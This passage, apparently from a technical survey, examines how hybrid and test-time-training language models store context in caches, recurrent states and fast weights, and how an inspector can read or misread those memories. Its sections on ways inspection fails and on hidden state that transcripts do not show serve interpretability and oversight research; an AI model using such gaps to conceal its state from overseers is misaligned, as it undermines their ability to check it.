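The state-only models could not retrieve a single dictionary value, yet in this experiment the recurrent state determined which value the model retrieved. It could do this because the cache stored the values. To answer the question about "mango", the Address block's state needs to hold only the target, "mango", which the model has just read in the question. The reader then uses this target to find "wood" in the cache.

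Split-prefill empties either the cache or the recurrent state before the model reads the question. In the cache-only test, the model writes a new target into the empty recurrent state as it reads the question, and attention can still look that target up in the cache. In the state-only test, the model also sets a target, but the cache entries that attention would search are gone. Michalak and Abreu concluded that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but their experiments removed attention, so they could not show whether attention depended on the recurrent layers for its query.

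Another result from Afendulev and colleagues fits this account. When they kept the cache in only the lower half of Qwen3.5-4B's attention layers, the model could no longer retrieve dictionary values. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers*, this model's main readers are layers 19, 23 and 27, all in the upper half.

For the nurse prompt, a hybrid's recurrent layers would carry "nurse" only a few tokens, to position 47 at the end of the prompt, and an attention layer would use it to fetch "Marta" from column 7. The dictionary prompts also repeat the key just before the answer, so the experiments don't show whether the state could keep a target intact over hundreds of tokens.

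The question doesn't have to contain the target. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. The model first has to work out "Alice", which the question doesn't mention. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried this intermediate answer to an attention layer, which used it to find the place. Moving Alice elsewhere in the story changed the answer to match, so the recurrent layers were not just carrying the place itself.

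### Facts the recurrent state can supply

Kale and colleagues also found that the recurrent state can store values. In the hybrids they studied, two to eight recurrent layers come after the last attention layer and so cannot pass a target on to attention. They replaced these layers' states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the kitchen, Alice's new place, over the garden by 2.7 on average. Four of the seven hybrids tested showed such an effect, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7.

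A shift of this size rarely changes the answer. If attention has already made "garden" 55 times as likely as "kitchen", a factor of 2.7 reduces this to about 20 times, and the model still predicts "garden". Leaving out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token raised by 22 percentage points the share of stories in which Nemotron-H's top prediction was the place stored in the state.

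Afendulev and colleagues counted only the model's actual answer, so their scores of zero can't rule out a weaker influence of this kind. The two studies also tested different models, and the effect depends on the task, since Nemotron-H's later layers didn't show it when the stories used numbers instead of places. A score of zero therefore means only that the state could not produce the right value by itself, not that it stored no values.

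### What an inspector would get wrong from one store

Someone who reads only the cache could find the instruction to answer in French and wrongly conclude that the model will follow it. Asking the model what it was told could mislead them in the same way, because the model can retrieve the instruction without acting on it. This may also apply to personas and other instructions about behavior. In an ordinary conversation, the cache and recurrent state come from the same text and should agree, but they can differ if software restores only one from a saved session or transfers them from another model.

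Someone who reads only the recurrent state, for example with Wang and Reid's lens, could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model has lost a dictionary it can still reproduce exactly. A high rank for "sleep" in a readout of the state is also weak evidence that the word was in the text.

Recovering most of the numbers in the recurrent state accurately does not guarantee recovering the ones that most affect the model's output. Cai and colleagues converted the memory of Qwen3.5-4B into a form that Qwen3.5-27B could use. One correction reduced the error in the converted recurrent state by 72 per cent, but it moved the larger model's predictions slightly further from normal, raising the KL divergence from 0.648 to 0.691. The correction evidently improved many numbers that had little effect on the output and made some important ones worse.

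Replacing the converted recurrent state with the one the larger model would have computed itself did help, reducing the divergence from 0.593 to 0.101 in a separate test. Replacing only the cache reduced it to 0.335, and replacing both reduced it to 0.017. These figures depend on how well the method converted each store, but they show that an accurate cache is not enough to reproduce a hybrid's behavior.

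A software fault can also make a full state look empty. Afendulev and colleagues warn that many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If the next input has several tokens, the model starts from an empty state and reports no error. In one model, restoring the state made no difference to the output scores until the researchers fed in the question one token at a time, which changed some scores by as much as 12.1. Control runs, in which the cache and recurrent state come from the same context, can look normal despite this fault because the cache alone can account for the answers. The researchers therefore compare the outputs produced with the restored state and with an empty state before they record any result.

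## Memories written by gradient steps during inference

The recurrent states of the hybrids above are matrices. Some newer models instead use a small neural network and train it as they process text, an approach known as test-time training (TTT). The slow weights stay fixed, so anything such a layer learns from the text must be stored in the small network's weights.

### A gradient step as a write

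A TTT layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, as attention does. It runs the key through the small network $f_W$ and compares the output with the value. A gradient step then changes the weights $W$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the layer runs the query through the updated network to get its output. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give the basic form:

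$$\ell_t(W) = \lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. This inner loop runs on every text, during both training and inference. During training, an outer loop also adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ and the slow weights that compute the queries, keys and values. The outer loop optimises next-token prediction, so the model learns to make writes that help later predictions.

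If the small network is a single matrix $S$, the gradient step is the delta rule. Halving the squared error to get rid of a factor of two,

$$\ell(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k - v \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla \ell(S) = (S k - v)\,k^{\top}$$

$$S - \beta\,\nabla \ell(S) = S + \beta\,(v - S k)\,k^{\top} = S\,(I - \beta k k^{\top}) + \beta\, v k^{\top}$$

The last expression is DeltaNet's update. In the earlier example with two pairs, the memory returned 1.8 instead of 5, and adding 3.2 times the key was a gradient step with $\beta = 1$.

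Changing the loss changes the update rule. The loss $-v^{\top} S k$ has gradient $-v k^{\top}$, so the step only adds an outer product to the state, as in plain linear attention. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert S \rVert^2$ to the squared error, so the step also decays the old state, multiplying it by $1 - \beta\lambda$.

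Most models pair the key and value of the same token. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a memory meant to predict what comes next should instead pair each value with the key of the previous token. In "The nurse on duty tonight is Marta", the usual method stores the value of "Marta" under the key of "Marta", while theirs stores it under the key of "is". Anyone who wants to look up the name has to know which pairing the model uses.

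### The main designs

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a network of one or more layers and add momentum and forgetting to the update:

$$P_t = \mu_t P_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + P_t$$

The model computes $\mu_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the current token. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. The momentum $P_t$ carries a surprise forward, so the tokens after a surprising one also have a large effect on the memory. In one version, the model queries the memory with the current segment of text, then applies attention to the results and the segment together. In the others, the memory runs beside an attention layer or before it.

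On its own, the memory scored 96, 80 and 81 per cent on three versions of a task that involves finding an item hidden in about 16,000 tokens, against 71, 5 and 0 for DeltaNet. Replacing the network with a single matrix lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 93 to 85 per cent, and removing forgetting lowered it to 86. However, these models had at most 760 million parameters, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper was hard to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices open.

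Updating the memory's weights after every few tokens makes poor use of a graphics processor. Cho, Chae and colleagues (2026) report in *MoNe* that layers that do this often reach less than 5 per cent of the hardware's peak speed. Large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) reaches up to 70 per cent by adding up the gradients over 2,000 to a million tokens before it changes the weights. Information can't pass through the memory between tokens in the same chunk, so the LaCT language models also use attention over a window of recent tokens.

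TTT-E2E, a design by Tandon and colleagues, does without the separate keys and values. The model predicts each next token of the prompt, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient step on its prediction error. The step changes the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. They explain the idea with a transformer that has no attention and so can use only the current token. After reading two tokens, it takes a gradient step on its error in predicting the second from the first, and its weights then contain some information about the first. The full model also has attention over the last 8,000 tokens, and each updated block has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training.

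With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, because the outer loop needs gradients of gradients. Some of the improvement in prediction doesn't come from memory, since TTT-E2E already predicts better in the first 1,000 tokens, before any gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only have to suit the current text, since later steps will adapt them. But the same model without the steps falls behind full attention as the context grows, so the steps do store useful information from distant text.

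Other designs write into a model that already exists. In-Place TTT turns the last matrix of an ordinary feed-forward layer into fast weights. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, give its update for one chunk as

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\hat{V}^{\top} Z$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the layer's hidden activations at each token, and the rows of $\hat{V}$ are targets made from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including the next one. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's own internal state after it has seen the next token as the target.

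In-Place TTT raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on questions about long chat histories from only 33.4 to 33.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gain to irrelevant chunks, which the model writes into its weights as strongly as relevant ones. When they strengthened only the writes from chunks that contained the answer, accuracy rose to 37.8 per cent. Strengthening the irrelevant writes lowered it to 29.6. Their fix scales each write by how strongly the chunk predicts the words of the question. This method needs the question before the model reads the document, so two people who ask different questions about the same document will produce different weights.

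*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which all layers share one pool of fast weights, so a low layer can read what a high layer wrote during the previous chunk. At 760 million parameters, sharing the pool raised average accuracy on a set of long-context retrieval tasks by 2.1 points, to 27.9 per cent. Blocking the reads between layers made the model worse.

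It isn't clear that these more complex memories work better than a matrix. *Modular TTT* (2026) systematically compared the components of such designs, and its best combination performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, which uses a matrix, at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

### What these memories keep

Tandon and colleagues also tested whether models could find items hidden in texts of 128,000 tokens. On the easiest version of the task, full attention found the item 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 per cent. TTT-E2E's attention window covers 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the text, so the item would fall inside it by chance about 6 per cent of the time. TTT-E2E's scores also matched the chance rate at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the model without gradient steps scored almost the same. The fast weights improved general prediction but made no measurable contribution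 to exact recall in this test.

Cho and colleagues got the opposite result. They attached a fast-weight memory to a frozen Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model reads the text in segments, then answers from the question and the memory alone. It found the hidden item 96 per cent of the time in texts of 128,000 tokens, and used about a fifth of the compute and peak memory needed to read the whole text as a prompt.

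The most likely explanation is the training. Cho and colleagues trained their memory so that the model could answer correctly from it, whereas next-token prediction does little to teach recall, as Lindqvist and Orvieto found for linear attention. Titans' high scores are harder to explain this way, because it was trained with next-token prediction on texts of 4,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues tested a LaCT-style layer that they consider similar in construction to Titans, and it scored no better than TTT-E2E.

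Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, doubt that test-time training layers store and retrieve anything in the usual sense. They retrained LaCT models with the inner gradient reversed, so that each step made the memory worse at returning the value for a key. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing queries with keys made almost no difference. Taking more inner steps in a trained model reduced the inner error but made predictions worse.

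The reversed gradient is weaker evidence than it sounds. LaCT's inner loss is $-v^{\top} f_W(k)$, so reversing its gradient amounts to storing $-v$ in place of $v$. The fast weights still hold the information, and the slow weights can learn to flip the sign back. Perplexity is also a poor test of recall, because few tokens depend on recall. The experiments do show that a low inner error doesn't guarantee a good memory, and that a model may read its fast weights with queries quite unlike the keys it wrote with.

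Their theorem is more useful to an inspector. If the last layer of the small network is a plain matrix, the output for a query $q$ after $t$ writes is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q)$$

where $W_0$ is the last layer's starting matrix, $g_i$ is the step size times the negative gradient of the inner loss with respect to the network's output at step $i$, and $\phi_i$ stands for the lower layers just before write $i$. The last layer is therefore a linear-attention memory, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as the addresses. But each write also changes the lower layers, so the model may store "Marta" under an address computed by $\phi_7$ and, after the write at position 47, look for it with $\phi_{48}$. When Liu and colleagues updated only the last layer, the addresses stayed fixed and perplexity fell to 15.93, the best of all the variants. They tested LaCT and an image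 model but not Titans, and the theorem doesn't cover networks whose last layer is nonlinear or has a bias.

### Everything that belongs to the state

Saving or inspecting such a memory requires copying the momentum buffer as well as the fast weights. Suppose that momentum keeps 90 per cent of its size at each step and that the fast weights do not decay. The gradient from "Marta" is then added to the weights at full strength at position 7, at 90 per cent at position 8, at 81 per cent at position 9 and so on, and these additions total ten times the first. Right after position 7, the weights contain only a tenth of the eventual write, and the rest is still to come from the momentum buffer.

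| Design | Weights that change | Also part of the state | When text enters the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | a small network in each memory layer | momentum, convolution history, attention cache in the versions with attention | at each token or segment |
| LaCT for language | three matrices per head | master accumulators, momentum, cache of the attention window | after each chunk |
| Elastic LaCT | three matrices | anchor weights, importance estimates | after each chunk |
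| TTT-E2E | feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks | cache of the last 8,000 tokens, tokens waiting for a full batch | every 1,000 tokens |
| In-Place TTT | the last matrix of chosen feed-forward layers | attention cache | after each chunk |
| Universal TTT | a pool that all layers share | master accumulators, momentum, cache of the attention window | after each chunk |

The master accumulators are running totals that the update rule keeps alongside the weights. The elastic version comes from *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026), in which Ma, Yu and colleagues found that LaCT's weights drift when it reconstructs scenes from long videos. After each chunk, their model pulls the weights it rates as important back towards an anchor, which is a slowly moving average of past weights.

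The state can be very large. TTT-E2E changes 88 million numbers in a model of 760 million parameters. The recurrent state of Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 35 times as large, contains less than half as many numbers.

The fast weights return to their learned starting values between sequences, as Cai and colleagues describe. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" because the model typically keeps no new skill once the memory is cleared. But whoever runs the model decides where a sequence ends. The memory that Cho and colleagues describe can be used to answer many questions and updated with more text later. If a service failed to reset such a memory between users, one user's text could affect another user's answers, and the second user's transcript would not show the cause.

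### Looking inside a nonlinear memory

If a memory is a matrix and its keys have 128 entries, 128 queries reveal everything it can return. The inspector sends in the 128 unit vectors, and every other answer is a weighted sum of those outputs. A nonlinear network has no such complete set of questions. Take a memory with keys of two numbers and one hidden unit:

$$f(k) = 50\,\max(0,\; 0.6\,k_1 + 0.8\,k_2 - 0.9)$$

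The memory returns 0 for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 5 for the key (0.6, 0.8). A matrix that returned 0 for the first two keys would return 0 for every key. An inspector who tried only those two keys would conclude that the memory was empty.

An arXiv search found no papers since June 2025 that decode the contents of memories written by gradient steps during inference, though it may have missed work that uses other terms. The closest studies measure how the memory is updated and used, not what it contains. *Decision Titan* (2026) plots the write strength, forgetting, momentum and inner loss at every step of a maze task, which shows when the memory changes. Cai and colleagues' probes detect which layers' writes affect which layers' reads.

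Querying the memory with chosen keys is the most direct method. Reading doesn't change the weights, so an inspector can try as many keys as they like and apply a lens or probe to the outputs. Choosing the keys is difficult. In a deep layer, the key for the nurse's name depends on the whole sentence, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest recording the queries the model produces. In a shared pool, the right key may come from a different layer. TTT-E2E has no separate keys, so the inspector can only run text through the model and see how its predictions have changed.

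An inspector can compare the weights before and after reading without any keys. For In-Place TTT, the difference is exactly the sum of the chunk updates. Each column is a vector that one hidden unit has begun to add to the residual stream, and the logit lens might turn that vector into words. The difference is harder to interpret for LaCT because a chunk of 4,096 tokens adds thousands of overlapping writes at once. The language version then rescales the update so that its main directions have similar strength, which hides the relative strengths the text gave them. In networks with several changing layers, the effect of a change in one layer also depends on the others. The size of the difference shows where the memory changed, but reveals little about its content.

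Replaying the text works for any design. The inspector starts from the same initial weights, runs the text again and reads the residual stream with the usual tools. They can also replace "Marta" with "Peter" and see what changes in the final weights and in the answers. Replay requires the full text and the original chunk boundaries. Deleting a sentence would shift every later token relative to those boundaries and change the later updates for reasons unrelated to its content, so a replacement with the same number of tokens is safer. Replay can take as much compute as the first reading, and it can't help when the text is gone, which is when an inspector would most need to read the memory.

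The model can also be trained to report what its memory holds. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, used transcripts from text-based games in which, for example, a key moves from the pantry to the bedroom. At least 4,096 tokens and 16 other changes later, they asked a question such as where the key is, and trained the slow weights on the answer. They ran each question on a copy of the state and then discarded the copy, so the answer never entered the continuing memory.

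This raised LaCT's score on a test of reasoning over long texts from 25.6 to 31.1 per cent, compared with extra training on the game texts alone. DeltaNet gained only 1.3 points on that test, which could be chance, and 3.3 points on finding hidden items. Kim and Kothari don't claim that the delay caused the gains, because any practice at answering questions might have produced them.

Even without the training, the throwaway copy is useful for inspection because, in a design that updates at every token, questioning the running model would write the question into the memory being inspected. As with other recurrent memories, though, a wrong answer may only mean that the model failed to retrieve the fact, and querying the memory with chosen keys might still recover it.

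### The implied weight change in an ordinary transformer

Some researchers describe ordinary transformers as learning in a similar way, although their weights don't change in use. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first matrix is $W$. For the current token, let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it. They show that the block gives the same result without the context if $W$ changes by

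$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$. The change is an outer product, so it has rank one. (This is the version without skip connections. With them, a vector has to change as well.)

Here is an example in two dimensions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

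With the context, the attention output is (1, 1), and $W$ turns it into (3, 3). Without the context, the output is (1, 0), and $W$ would give (2, 0). Since $W\delta$ is (1, 3), the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the new matrix turns (1, 0) into (3, 3), as required.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind of block used in Gemma and to multi-layer networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and checks it on a five-layer transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt.

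Earlier accounts made the stronger claim that the model performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the value at 3. A learner predicts $wx$, starting with $w = 0$. One gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, summed over both pairs, gives $w = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the learner predicts 3. Linear attention also returns $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$ if the $x$ values are the keys and query, the $y$ values are the values, and the output is scaled by 0.1. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that simplified transformer blocks trained on such problems can work this way.

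That result shows that attention can perform a gradient step. It is weak evidence about language models, which use softmax attention and are trained mostly on text other than lists of solved regression problems. A single gradient step on all the examples also gives the same answer whatever their order, whereas a language model's answer can change when they are rearranged. Dherin and colleagues call their own derivation for linear attention an "existence proof" because it requires specially chosen weights. Their general result also takes the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since any series of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss.

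The identity holds for every such block, including an untrained one, so it can't show that a model has learned anything. It also doesn't give an inspector any new state to examine, because the computer never calculates $\Delta W$ and the stored $W$ keeps its values from training. Calculating $\Delta W$ requires $\delta$, which requires running attention over the cache, so anything the implied change contains about the nurse comes from the cache.

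The change isn't unique. In the example, the second column of $\Delta W$ could hold any numbers, because the second entry of $a$ is zero. The formula gives the smallest change that works. The required change also differs from token to token. For a token whose attention output without the context is (0, 1), the matrix above gives (1, 3), the same as the original $W$, so this token would need a different $\Delta W$ to reproduce the context's effect.

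With linear attention, part of the formula corresponds to a stored matrix. The term $\delta$ is the query multiplied by the sum of $v k^{\top}$ over the context, and this sum is the recurrent state. An inspector can read that state directly, but the implied change to $W$ also depends on the current token.

Dherin and colleagues also use the idea to compress prompts by approximating the changes for many tokens with one fixed "thought patch". If someone adds that patch to $W$ and drops the prompt, comparing the weights with the originals will show an actual change.
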